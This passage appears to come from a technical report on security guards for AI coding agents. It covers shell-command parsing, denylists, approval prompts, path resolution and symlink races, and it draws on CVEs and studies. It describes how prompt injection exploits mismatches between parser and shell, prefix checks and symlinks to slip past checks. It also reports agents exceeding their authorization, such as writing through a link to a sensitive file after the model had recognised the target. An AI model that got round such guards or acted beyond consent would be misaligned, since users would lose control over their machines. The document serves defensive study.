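The same model wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages. Windowing would make the model nearly useless for long documents in those languages unless the operator changed the threshold.

Chen and colleagues measured how false alarms grew with the number of chunks, averaged over six guards:

| Chunk length | Text of 256 words | Text of 4,096 words | Text of 32,768 words |
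|---|---|---|---|
| 64 words | 21.8% (4 chunks) | 44.3% (64 chunks) | 75.5% (512 chunks) |
| 512 words | 14.2% (1 chunk) | 22.2% (8 chunks) | 34.9% (64 chunks) |

Choosing the settings by length avoided the worst of these combinations, but the overall false-alarm rate on the benchmark still rose from 16.9% to 29.4% with chunking and to 21.9% with sharpening. The rates for ordinary documents could be higher or lower. Some of the safe passages are meant to resemble harmful ones, which raises the benchmark's rates, but the surrounding Wikipedia text had already passed a filter, which lowers them.

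An operator can send only the flagged windows to a larger classifier instead of raising the threshold for each window. Astroware's developers suggest using their larger model this way for borderline prompts.

### Size caps and timeouts in rule-based guards

Truncation also occurs in guards that contain no language model. For example, a web firewall that inspects only the first 8 kilobytes of each request forwards most of a large upload unchecked. A guard also needs to measure an input's size after decoding, since a small compressed file can expand far beyond the guard's limit.

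Shell commands raise the same problem, because one line can join many smaller commands. A guard that splits the line into parts but stops after a fixed number can leave some unchecked. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code runs a compound command without a prompt only if every part qualifies, but applies a deny rule if any part matches. A guard can therefore block a line as soon as it finds one forbidden part, but must read the whole line before approving it.

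Since July 2026, Claude Code has always prompted for confirmation before running a command longer than 10,000 characters, according to *Claude Code v2.1.213 to v2.1.214 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026). Anthropic explains that such commands exceed what its analysis parses. The limit is easy to enforce because the guard can count characters without parsing the command, but it also interrupts some legitimate work, such as a command that contains the full text of a file it is about to create.

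A timeout acts as an unintended size limit, because longer inputs usually take longer to check. If the system allows an action whenever the guard runs out of time, inputs above some length get through unchecked. That length changes with the server's workload, so an input that is fully checked when the server is quiet may get through unchecked when it is busy.

People who approve actions face a similar limit when the screen shows only part of a call. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) describes an April fix that made Claude Code's transcript show certain multi-line commands in full, because the shortened display could mislead the user. In October, Anthropic changed its list of recently blocked actions so that users can't approve a call from it unless they can read the whole call, even when it is too long for the terminal window.

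### Failing open, failing closed and refusing long inputs

Every guard eventually receives an input it can't finish checking. If the guard fails open, the action goes ahead and the user notices nothing. This is the most convenient result, but it violates the safety condition whenever the unchecked part contains a forbidden action. Failing open is reasonable only if another barrier limits the damage, such as when the agent works on a disposable copy of the files.

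A system can fail open even when its developers meant it to fail closed. Claude Code lets users add hooks, their own programs that run at set points and can block an action. Ishikawa lists a bug in which a hook's signal to block had no effect if the rest of its output was in the wrong format. In November, Anthropic gave developers who build agents with its software kit an option to block the action when a hook callback fails, instead of letting it run. Developers have to turn this option on, so it is worth testing what happens when a hook crashes.

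Failing closed protects the user but interrupts the work. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Error reference* describes what happens when it can't reach a decision:

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| The classifier is overloaded | The system does not approve the action, and the agent usually retries |
| The verdict is unreadable | The system blocks the action |
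| The conversation is too long for the classifier | The user gets a permission prompt |
| The conversation is too long and no user is present | The run stops |

The run stops in the last case because the conversation can only grow, so trying again would not help. Someone who leaves an agent working overnight may find the task half finished. Searches, file reads and edits inside the working folder skip the classifier and continue as usual, which limits the damage. In November, Anthropic also added a setting that denies an action instead of waiting for an answer to a prompt, so the agent can try something else.

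Handing the decision to a person is a compromise, but its benefit depends on how carefully people review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure across several comparisons, including a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the comparisons don't single out very long conversations. If the result holds there too, the permission prompt replaces the classifier with a reviewer who is no more reliable, just when there is the most to read.

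A classifier that flagged too many harmless actions would also soon return the user to manual approvals, because auto mode switches to them after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

A guard can also refuse any input above a published limit before it starts checking. This is stricter than failing closed on a timeout but more predictable, since the same input always gets the same answer and the error message can state the limit. It works well for account names, file paths and most commands, which are rarely long, but badly for the rental contract, which the user wants the agent to read in full. Splitting the contract into smaller files would get each one past the limit, but the guard would check them one at a time while the model combined them in its conversation.

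When a conversation becomes too long for the classifier, Anthropic recommends compacting it, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Astroware's developers warned that summaries can lose important details, and a summary could omit, for example, a user's earlier request to leave one booking alone. But the agent also works from the compacted conversation, so a hidden instruction that the summary omits no longer reaches the classifier or the agent.

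## Shell commands that change after they are checked

A guard can read a short command in full and still approve the wrong action, because the shell rewrites the command before running it. The shell follows fixed rules, but the result can depend on information that is not in the command, such as the location of the user's home folder or today's date.

### From text to an argument list

On Linux and macOS, the shell converts the line that the agent wrote into an argument list, a series of separate strings that begins with the program's name. The program receives this list, not the original line. Most shells roughly follow POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems.

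Suppose an agent wants to copy some notes and put the current year in the new file name:

`cp "meeting notes.txt" "$HOME/notes-$(date +%Y).txt"`

If the user is Anna and the year is 2026, a POSIX shell handles the line like this:

1. It cuts the text into words at spaces and at operators such as `;`, except where quotes protect them. Here it finds three words, which still have their quotes.
2. It works out the structure of the line, in this case one command with two arguments. Other lines contain loops, several commands or a redirection, which sends a program's output to a file.
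3. It expands variables, so `$HOME` becomes `/home/anna`. It also performs command substitution, which means that it runs the command inside `$( )` and inserts the output, `2026`.
4. It splits the results of unquoted expansions into further words, at the characters stored in a variable named `IFS` (normally the space, tab and newline). Both expansions here are inside quotes, so this step changes nothing.
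5. It replaces unquoted patterns such as `*.txt` with the names of matching files. This line has none.
6. It removes the quotes.

The shell then looks for a program named `cp`, usually by searching the folders listed in the variable `PATH`, and starts it with this argument list:

`["cp", "meeting notes.txt", "/home/anna/notes-2026.txt"]`

The shell splits text before and after expansion, so a guard that splits only once may get a different number of words than the shell does. If Anna's home folder were `/home/anna smith` and the agent had left out the second pair of quotes, `cp` would have received three file names instead of two.

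Command substitution causes a harder problem. If a `cp` command contains `$(date)`, the shell runs `date` before it starts `cp`. In general, a guard cannot find out what an inner command will print without running it. Running `date` is harmless, but running other commands would mean performing the action before deciding whether to allow it.

### Four levels of analysis

Guards for shell commands differ in how many of these steps they reproduce:

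| Level | What the guard sees in the `cp` command | What it still cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Matching raw text | A row of characters that starts with `cp` | Where words and commands begin and end |
| Splitting into tokens | Three words, without their quotes | Which words contain further commands |
| Building a syntax tree | A `cp` command with a `date` command inside it | What the expansions will produce |
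| Evaluating or escalating expansions | The final arguments, or a reason to ask someone | What the program will do with its arguments |

A guard that checks the raw text of a command fails on simple differences in how the command is written. The commands `cat notes.txt` and `cat "notes.txt"` produce the same argument list, but a rule for the exact text of the first does not match the second. Adding more patterns helps only a little, because the shell allows so many ways to write the same arguments.

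A tokenizer that follows the shell's quoting rules removes that difference. But it still produces a flat list of words, so a guard that checks only the first word of the `cp` command would never check `date`.

A syntax tree shows the nested command, both sides of a pipe and the body of a loop, so the guard can apply its rules to each one. Much of this benefit is lost if the guard then compares the raw text of each part, because the same command can be written in different ways. The parser also has to use the grammar of the shell that will run the command. For example, zsh, the default shell on macOS, normally skips the word splitting that POSIX requires after an unquoted variable is expanded.

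At the last level, the guard resolves the expansions it can and escalates the rest, usually by asking the user. It can safely look up `$HOME` because reading a variable has no side effects, but the result is useful only if the shell later uses the same value. CVE-2026-22708, a flaw in the code editor Cursor, arose because a command's effect could depend on the environment as well as on the command's text.

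A guard that checks only a command's text must either approve only commands that are safe in every environment where they might run, or control the environment itself.

Even a guard that parses a command's arguments perfectly can miss some of the command's effects. For example, `make test` is two plain words, so all four kinds of guard parse it correctly. But `make` runs whatever instructions the project's Makefile lists under `test`, and the agent may have edited that file a minute earlier.

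### Continue's staged evaluator

In June 2026, Adversa AI's *GuardFall* reported that ten of eleven open-source agents left the boundary between agent and shell exploitable. The exception was Continue, a coding assistant that runs inside code editors. Its guard gives each command one of three verdicts: run it, ask the user, or refuse. It reaches the verdict in five stages:

1. It splits the command into tokens with a library that follows the shell's quoting rules.
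2. It looks for variable expansions. If it finds any, it asks the user about the whole command, whatever program the command starts.
3. It extracts each command substitution and evaluates the inner command by the same procedure. The outer command can't receive a more lenient verdict than the inner one.
4. It checks where pipes lead. If one program's output flows into a shell or into an interpreter such as Python, it asks the user, because it doesn't analyse what the interpreter will run.
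5. It compares the command with a list of destructive ones, such as formatting a disk, and refuses any match regardless of the user's own settings.

The `cp` command would reach the user at stage 2 because it contains `$HOME`. The guard doesn't need to resolve the variable, only to detect that the text alone doesn't determine what the command will do. In effect the most severe verdict applies, as in Louck and colleagues' scanner, so a later stage cannot undo an earlier warning.

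Adversa AI tested the evaluator on 21 commands written to get past it and 12 openly destructive commands. The evaluator approved none of them automatically. When Adversa AI ran the whole Continue program with its default settings, the program refused or asked about each of 24 harmful commands.

These test sets are small and hand-made, and Adversa AI acknowledges that the design can still miss some nested commands and many harmful options of ordinary programs. Commands marked "asked" may also still run, because the user can approve them.

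Continue also has a command-line version with an unattended mode, `--auto`, which runs commands that would otherwise need the user's approval. In that mode, 18 of the 24 commands ran or would have run. The other six were on the list of commands that Continue always refuses.

The evaluator had analysed the commands as well as before, but the software discarded its middle verdict, which was to ask for permission. Adversa AI recommends that the command-line version adopt the editor version's rule that no setting can suppress these requests. An unattended run would then need another way to handle them, such as refusing the command and letting the agent try something else.

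With this design, developers must often confirm harmless commands. Everyday work frequently involves variables such as `$HOME` and commands like `mkdir -p "$(date +%Y-%m)"`, which creates a folder named after the current month. Adversa AI says that a developer has to confirm several of these per session, and that the `--auto` mode exists because of this friction. A guard could prompt less often by resolving a few common variables itself, provided it also makes sure the shell uses the same values.

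Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could build the five stages into another agent in about two days. It also suggests running the same test commands before every release and holding the release back if the guard does worse than before. These tests would catch a repaired mismatch that returns after someone rewrites the parser, though they can't prove that the guard is sound.

### Mismatches in released guards

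Vendors' security advisories describe several guards that parsed commands differently from the shell. Claude Code runs some commands without asking because they only read data. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), errors in how it parsed `IFS` and short command-line options let an attacker who could get text into the agent's context bypass the read-only check and run arbitrary code. MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) lists version 1.0.93 as the fix. According to Anthropic's documentation, in manual mode, where the user approves actions, Claude Code now asks before running any command that changes `IFS` or `PATH`, even if the rest of the command only reads data.

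A syntax tree can be insufficient for checking a shell command. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the guard in Mistral Vibe, Mistral's coding agent, used a static parser, which analyses a command without running it. The parser treated part of a line as plain text, but Bash expanded that part at run time and executed it as a command. Mistral fixed the flaw in version 2.25.4 on 12 September 2026, about a month before the advisory appeared.

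The guard in Roo Code, another coding agent, removed redirections from a command before comparing it with the allowlist. Its pattern for finding redirections was too broad and sometimes removed other text that mattered. The guard then checked the shortened copy, while Bash received the original command. This is the same mistake as in the example of the account `anna`. The flaw, CVE-2026-110202, affects users who have turned on automatic approval, and an instruction hidden in a project file can be enough to trigger it.

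Roo Code's guard had failed to match the shell's behavior before, in different ways. OSV's *CVE-2025-65946* (2025) records an error in validating commands for zsh, which let Roo Code automatically run commands that were not on its allowlist. The developers fixed it in version 3.26.7. NIST's *CVE-2026-63108* describes an ordering error in which the parser replaced variable expansions with placeholders before looking for commands nested inside them. VulnCheck's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Parser Word-Boundary Mismatch* describes a flaw in which the parser and Bash ended a word at different places near a comment. VulnCheck assigns that flaw to MITRE's interpretation-conflict class.

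The last release of Roo Code, 3.54.0, still contains the three flaws from 2026. Its developers archived the project in May and "don't encourage anyone to use it", as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81835* (2026) quotes them. The series also illustrates the problem that Sassaman and colleagues described. Each repair brings a second parser closer to Bash in one respect, but Bash is a large language, and the repair doesn't show that the parser handles the rest of it correctly.

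Some mismatches occur without a shell. Many programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option that changes their behavior, and any other argument as data. Anthropic's Python software kit for building agents passed a session identifier to a command-line program without checking it. Cornelißen reports that the program read an identifier beginning with a hyphen as an option, which could make it run arbitrary commands. Only applications that accepted session identifiers from outsiders were at risk, and version 0.2.121 fixed the flaw in July 2026. Developers who replace shell strings with argument lists avoid the shell's rewriting, but they still have to consider how the receiving program distinguishes options from data.

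### What Claude Code's command rules cover

According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, users can write rules that deny a command, require a confirmation prompt or allow it. Claude Code checks the rules in that order and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. In a rule such as `Bash(npm test *)`, which covers a common way of running a project's tests, the star matches any text.

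As with compound commands, Claude Code has stricter conditions for approving a command than for refusing one. A deny rule applies even when the forbidden part is inside a loop or a command substitution. An allow rule for `npm test` also covers `NODE_ENV=test npm test`, because `NODE_ENV` is on a short list of safe variables. If the command sets a variable that isn't on the list, the allow rule no longer applies, but a deny rule still does. Unclear commands therefore tend to trigger a prompt instead of being approved.

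Some programs run other programs, such as `timeout` in `timeout 30 npm test`, which runs the tests and stops them if they are still running after 30 seconds. Claude Code removes a fixed set of these wrappers before it compares a command with the rules, so a rule for `npm test` still matches. It does not remove tools such as `docker exec`, which runs a command inside a container. An allow rule that names only such a tool approves any command that follows it, and Anthropic advises users to include the inner command in the rule.

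Claude Code's rules also treat some programs individually, which Continue's evaluator mostly doesn't do. For example, `find` searches for files, but some of its options delete files or run other programs. A general allow rule for `find` doesn't cover those uses, so Claude Code prompts the user. It also prompts when a command passes an unquoted file name pattern to a program with risky options, because the shell could expand the pattern to a name that the program treats as an option.

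Other checks depend on where a command runs. The version-control program `git` can run scripts stored in the folder where it starts, so Claude Code asks for the user's approval before running a line that changes to a different folder and then runs `git`. It does this even though changing folders and checking `git`'s status are each harmless on their own. It also asks for approval when it cannot fully parse a command, instead of treating the command as read-only.

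Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that the agent usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The same program can be started in ways that the rule does not match. Patterns that try to limit arguments are also fragile. For example, a rule meant to restrict a download program to one website can fail if the address appears elsewhere in the command, is stored in a variable, or redirects to a different site. Anthropic recommends an operating-system sandbox for limits that must hold however the agent writes the command.

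### Denylists with flawless matching

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, measured how common coverage gaps are in the denylists people write for agents. They collected 1,709 denylists, with 13,332 rules in total, from public projects that use Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or the open-source agent OpenCode. They assumed the agents match these rules without error, so their results exclude misreadings.

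One of the lists forbids six common programs from displaying files with `.env` in their names. These files often hold passwords, and the rule is evidently meant to stop the agent from reading them, but an ordinary Linux system has many more programs that can display a file.

Chen and Lin turn this into a definition. A denylist blocks an operation, such as reading a file, if it stops at least one command that performs it. It blocks the operation fully if it stops every such command, and incompletely if it misses any. For each operation, the share of fragile lists is

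**lists that block the operation incompletely / all lists that block it**

The definition leaves out operations that a list does not address at all, since its author may have had no wish to prevent them.

Chen and Lin built a tool called ShellSieve to find the missing commands. A language model reads a program's documentation and proposes which of seven file operations the program can perform. The tool then tries each proposal in an isolated environment and looks for the effect. For example, it counts a program as able to read a file only if a unique marker from a test file appears in the program's output. The model's wrong proposals therefore don't create false findings, but the model may overlook some programs, so the true gaps are probably larger.

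Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that tried to block it were fragile. Chen and Lin also counted how many commands an author would have to add to close the gap on a standard installation of Debian, a version of Linux:

| Operation | Average number of commands to add | Range across lists |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 217 | 200–222 |
| Create a file | 98 | 63–180 |
| Write to a file | 97 | 5–106 |
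| Delete a file | 54 | 38–58 |
| Copy a file | 39 | 27–40 |
| Change owner or group | 11 | 7–12 |
| Change permissions | 3 | 1–13 |

A list would need 180 more rules on average, and 603 in the worst case, to fully cover the operations it addresses. The average is below 217 because many lists do not try to prevent reading. These numbers also depend on the machine, since a container with only a few dozen programs would need far fewer rules, and a developer's laptop gains commands whenever someone installs a package.

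Chen and Lin found that more than 44.4% of lists were fragile at every level of project popularity, and more than 46.2% were fragile for each of the three agents. Only 11 lists came from projects with at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, so the study provides little evidence about the most popular projects.

Authors more often missed programs that few people use, which suggests that they didn't know about these programs. Programs that perform several of the seven operations also got past more lists, a median of 664 compared with 281 for programs that perform only one. Authors may leave these versatile programs off their lists because they need them for ordinary work, although Chen and Lin did not ask authors for their reasons.

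Chen and Lin reject a third explanation, that people who write blocklists overlook programs whose abilities are hard to discover. Of the programs whose short public help page mentions an operation, 40.1% got past a list that tried to block that operation, compared with 5.7% of the rest. This is limited evidence against the explanation, because a program whose help page mentions reading files is more likely to be able to read files. The first group would therefore have the higher rate even if obscurity caused some of the omissions.

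How much a gap in a denylist matters depends on what the list is for. Chen and Lin assume an attacker who knows the list and controls which commands the agent proposes, so one missing command is enough. An agent that makes an honest mistake will usually make it with a familiar command, which a short denylist may well catch. Anthropic describes deny rules as covering the usual form of a command, which fits the more modest purpose of catching mistakes.

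In auto mode, Claude Code ignores a user's allow rules for programs that can run arbitrary code, so that these programs cannot skip the classifier. It identifies them from a built-in list, but Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard utility that can also run arbitrary code. The omission affects only people who have written an allow rule for that utility. Anthropic had already acknowledged in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

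### Approval fatigue

An agent usually asks the user to approve commands that match no rule. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of these prompts and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Chen and Lin cite the 93% figure to argue that the category of commands needing approval has largely become an allowlist, which leaves the denylist as the main safeguard. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an acceptance rate of 97%.

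A high acceptance rate does not by itself prove carelessness. If 97 of every 100 prompts concern harmless commands, a perfectly attentive user would accept 97. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which more strongly suggests carelessness with commands, but they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic's controlled study with paid testers. During a coding task, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among those who had seen at least 50 prompts.

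The testers were not working on their own machines or projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user would. That doesn't easily explain the difference between early and late prompts, because the stakes were equally low throughout. The difference also matters for Continue's design, which relies on prompts for everything it cannot resolve, because each unnecessary prompt about `$HOME` may make the user slightly less likely to notice an important one.

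Many users avoid the prompts by writing very broad rules. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Claude Code limits what a single approval can cover, which reduces the damage from a hasty click. It offers "don't ask again" only if the prompt can display everything the new rule would allow. When the user chooses this option for a compound command, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, so approving one long command does not approve others that start the same way.

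Auto mode's classifier judges a command by its likely effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to evaluate the script's contents. None of the four levels of command analysis would do this. In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

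In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the command's danger but wrongly determined that the user had consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. More accurate parsing would not have prevented these errors.

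## File paths and web addresses with more than one spelling

A command's final arguments may not be enough for a guard to determine what the command will access. Many arguments are file paths or web addresses, which are names that the operating system or the network resolves later. A file can have many names, and the file that a name refers to can change over time.

### How an operating system resolves a path

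The operating system follows a path one part at a time. Suppose an agent works in the folder `/home/anna` and asks for `docs/plan.txt`. The path doesn't start with a slash, so the system begins in the working folder, looks up `docs` there, and then looks up `plan.txt` inside `docs`. A single dot stands for the current folder and two dots for the folder above, so `docs/./plan.txt` and `docs/drafts/../plan.txt` usually lead to the same file as `docs/plan.txt`.

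Any part of a path can also be a symbolic link, a file that stores another path. When the system reaches a link, it continues from the stored path. People use links, for example, to make `docs/latest` always lead to the current year's folder.

The text of a path does not determine where it leads, because the path may contain links. Suppose `docs/latest` is a link to `/archive/2026`, and the agent asks for `docs/latest/../plan.txt`. A guard that simplifies the path as text cancels `latest` against `..` and gets `docs/plan.txt`. Linux follows the link to `/archive/2026` first, then goes up to `/archive` and opens `/archive/plan.txt`. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025), which discusses file functions in the Go programming language, explains that Windows cancels the parts before following links.

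Systems also disagree about which names are the same. With default settings and the usual file systems, the differences are:

| | Linux | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator between folders | `/` | `/` | `\` or `/` |
| `Notes.txt` and `notes.txt` | two files | one file | one file |
| "é" as one character, or as "e" plus an accent | two files | one file | two files |

Windows reserves some names for devices, so a program that tries to create a file called `CONOUT$` prints to the screen instead. Neil also points out that a path beginning with a single backslash is not absolute on Windows, because it depends on the current drive. A guard written and tested on Linux can therefore misread paths on Windows.

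### Sibling folders and string prefixes

A guard that only checks whether a requested path begins with the text of the permitted folder's path can let an agent into other folders. For example, if the permitted folder is `/home/anna/docs`, the check also accepts `/home/anna/docs-private/diary.txt`, which is in a different folder.

Comparing whole components avoids the confusion. Split the permitted folder into components d₁, …, dₘ and the requested path into p₁, …, pₙ. The path is inside the folder if

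**n ≥ m, and pᵢ = dᵢ for every i from 1 to m.**

Here the third component of the folder's path is `docs` and the third component of the diary's path is `docs-private`, so the check correctly fails. The guard has to resolve both paths first, because an unresolved path can pass the check and still lead outside the folder through `..`. The comparison also has to follow the file system's rules on letter case.

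Two of Anthropic's products had the prefix flaw. One was its filesystem server for MCP, which lets agents read and write files inside a list of allowed folders. Beber, who describes the flaw in *EscapeRoute*, reported it to Anthropic on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged it on 1 May and fixed it in version 2025.7.1, released on 1 July. The maintainers' advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) reproduces, attributes the flaw to a colliding path prefix.

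The other was Claude Code, which is supposed to stay inside the folder where the user starts it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) attributes that flaw to "prefix matching instead of canonical path comparison". To exploit it, an attacker needed a folder with a matching prefix and a way to get untrusted text into the agent's context. Anthropic fixed it in version 0.2.111, again after a report from Beber. The mistake is easy to miss because an ordinary test with one folder inside the permitted folder and one elsewhere still passes.

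Beber found a second flaw in the filesystem server, CVE-2025-53109, in how it handled links. The server resolved links before deciding whether to allow a request, and it correctly raised an error when a link led outside the allowed folders. But the code that caught this error also handled new files, which the server can't resolve because they don't exist yet. For a new file, the code reasonably checked the folder that would contain it. But it ran the same check after every error, so when a link led outside the allowed folders, it checked the folder where the link was stored, found that this folder was allowed, and approved the request.

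The guard read the path correctly but then discarded the result, much as Continue's unattended mode discarded the verdict "ask". The exception for new files should apply only when the system reports that a file does not exist, and a failed permission check should end the request. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) also lists 2025.7.1 as the repaired version. The security company Miggo analysed the patch for the prefix flaw and reports that a new containment function replaced the prefix comparison.

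### Letter case in Cursor

The code editor Cursor asks for confirmation before its agent changes certain configuration files, because those files can determine which programs the editor starts. Versions up to 1.6.23 checked for the exact spelling of the protected files' paths, including capitalization. On a system that ignores case, the agent could therefore change a protected file without confirmation if the path was capitalized differently. *CVE-2025-59944 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, says a prompt injection could use this flaw to run code on the user's machine.

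Lakera, the security company whose researcher Brett Gustafson reported the flaw, says redundant dots in the path had the same effect. Cursor 1.7 fixed both problems by normalizing paths and ignoring case when comparing them.

Ignoring case is safe here even on Linux, because the list names protected files and the worst result is an unnecessary prompt. On Linux, an allowlist would need an exact comparison, as it does for look-alike letters.

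The case gives little support for Lakera's broader conclusion that developers should design guardrails around intent instead of syntax. Cursor's rule already named the right files, and a better comparison fixed the flaw. A guard that judged intent would still have to determine which file a path refers to.

A month later, GCVE (2025) published another advisory about Cursor's protection of sensitive files, involving quirks in how NTFS, the main Windows file system, handles paths. Folding case had removed only one source of alternative spellings. A guard can avoid comparing spellings by using the operating system to check whether two paths lead to the same file. Most systems give each file an identifying number that stays the same however a program spells the path.

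### GhostApproval

In July 2026 the security company Wiz published *GhostApproval*, a study of symbolic links in six coding assistants. It reports that a project from an untrusted source could contain a link that looked like an ordinary settings file but led to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's machine. When the developer asked the assistant to set up the project, the assistant could follow the link and write to that file.

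All six assistants were vulnerable, but they failed at different points:

| Assistant | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button after the write | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Augment | No prompt for reading or writing | Acknowledged the reports, no fix announced |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | Held the case to be outside its threat model |
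| Cursor | A preview with the link's name | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name | Fixed in May 2026 |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons after the write | Acknowledged the report, no fix announced |

The three vendors that fixed the flaw took roughly three months from report to release.

Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity relied on the user to approve the action, but the user misread it because the screen showed the link's name instead of its target. Amazon Q, Augment and Windsurf wrote to the file before the user could decide, so even an accurate prompt would have come too late.

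In several cases, the model noticed where the link led. Claude Code's reasoning identified the real target, but its prompt mentioned only an edit to the settings file. Augment's model also recognized the target and wrote to it anyway. Beber had seen something similar in the filesystem server, where Claude checked its list of allowed folders afterward and remarked that it had used one not on the list. What the model notices protects users only if the software passes it to the component or person that decides whether to allow the action. Having the software resolve the link itself would be safer still, since the model may not notice every time.

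Anthropic rejected the report in February. It replied that the case "falls outside our current threat model" because the user had confirmed trust in the folder at the start of the session and then approved the edit. Wiz answered that consent means little if the prompt names a harmless file and the write goes to a different one.

Anthropic's position has some merit, because a malicious project that the user has agreed to trust can do damage in other ways, such as through a build script that the agent runs. A more accurate prompt would not stop those. But trusting a folder most naturally means trusting its contents, and the link led out of the folder. The prompt was the user's chance to catch this, but it didn't show where the link led.

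The first of the two consents, the trust prompt, has also failed before. Rashidi confirmed two earlier flaws in Claude Code. Before the user had answered the prompt, one let a project run code and the other let it send out data, including the user's Anthropic API keys. Anthropic fixed them in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65, both older than the version Wiz studied.

Wiz found that Claude Code versions from 2.1.173 resolve links and warn the user before writing to sensitive files, as Wiz had asked. On 7 July Anthropic told Wiz that it had shipped the warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report, as a result of an internal review. Wiz's table lists a later version of Claude Code, 2.1.42. It is unclear from the two accounts whether the early warning missed the case that Wiz tested.

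Wiz recommends that assistants resolve links before they show a prompt, warn explicitly when the target is outside the project, and write nothing until the user agrees.

### When the file changes after the check

Resolving a link before showing the prompt doesn't prevent the file from changing before the user answers. The user may take a minute, and in that time another program, or a second agent working in the same folder, can replace the file with a link to somewhere else. If the assistant then opens the original path, the system resolves it again and follows the new link.

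Races of this kind are an old problem. *Portably Preventing File Race Attacks with User-Mode Path Resolution* counts 462 vulnerabilities described as symlink attacks in the US database between 1998 and 2007, and says such races are notoriously hard to prevent portably, sometimes even for experts. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* says they persist because the standard file functions in most languages were designed for convenience, not for use alongside an adversary.

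Neil considers it sufficient to check the path's text when no attacker can reach the file system. That condition usually doesn't hold for an agent, which can unpack an archive that contains links or run a project's script that creates them. Untrusted content can therefore change the folder between two of the agent's own calls. Rashidi observes that researchers study race conditions and MCP threats separately, although both involve checking a state that can change before it is used.

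Some measures shorten the interval or limit the damage. An issue on GitHub's *Security Report* page describes two that Anthropic's MCP file server uses and a different one lacked. Anthropic's server creates new files in a mode that fails if anything, including a link, already exists under that name. To change an existing file, it writes the new content to a temporary file and renames that file over the old one, which replaces a link instead of writing through it. However, both measures protect only the last part of the path. If someone replaces an earlier folder in the path with a link, the temporary file and the renamed one can both end up in the wrong place.

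File handles provide a more complete solution. When a program opens a file or folder, the operating system returns a handle, a number that refers to the opened object itself and not to its name. If someone later renames the object or puts a link in its place, the handle still refers to the original. A file tool can use this as follows:

1. At the start of the session, open the permitted folder and keep its handle.
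2. For each request, look up the path starting from that handle, and refuse any step that would lead outside.
3. Check the file that this lookup opened, and show its real location if a person has to approve.
4. Read or write through the same handle, without using the path again.

The check and the write now apply to the same file, however long the user takes to answer. Another program can still change the file's contents in the meantime, so an approval based on those contents requires checking that they haven't changed before the write. Some programs also empty an existing file when they open it for writing, so step 3 must open the file in a way that keeps its contents.

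Go 1.24 added `os.Root`, which restricts file access to a chosen folder. It allows links and `..` that stay inside the folder and refuses those that leave it. On Unix systems, it builds on `openat`, an older system call that opens a file relative to a folder's handle. A Go design proposal notes that `openat` alone is not enough, because it accepts absolute paths and follows links out of the folder. `os.Root` therefore checks each part of the path, which makes long paths slower to open.

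Linux can do the whole job in its kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* documents a call, available since Linux 5.6, that opens a file under restrictions the program chooses:

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Refuses any path that leaves the folder, and all absolute paths and links |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | Treats the folder as the top of the file system, so absolute paths start there |
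| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | Refuses every symbolic link |
| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | Refuses to cross into another mounted file system, such as a second disk |

The kernel applies these restrictions while it resolves the path, so there is no gap between checking the path and opening the file. If folders move during the lookup and the kernel can't confirm that a ".." stayed inside the permitted folder, it returns an error, and the program can try again.

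`RESOLVE_BENEATH` is probably the better default for an agent because it would refuse a request for `/plan.txt`. `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` would open `/home/anna/docs/plan.txt` without an error, and a log of requested paths would record the wrong file. Refusing all links is stricter, but according to the manual, links are very common and a general ban can break working systems.

Even specialists have made mistakes in this code. In version 13, FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, replaced an earlier option of the same kind that a bug had made effectively insecure. In 2026 Go fixed a flaw in `os.Root`, CVE-2026-39822. Its developers had assumed that an instruction not to follow links also covered names ending in a slash, but on Unix a trailing slash makes the system follow the link. The fix first removes trailing slashes and separately records that they were present. The developers also added differential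 tests, which run each operation with and without the restriction and compare the results.

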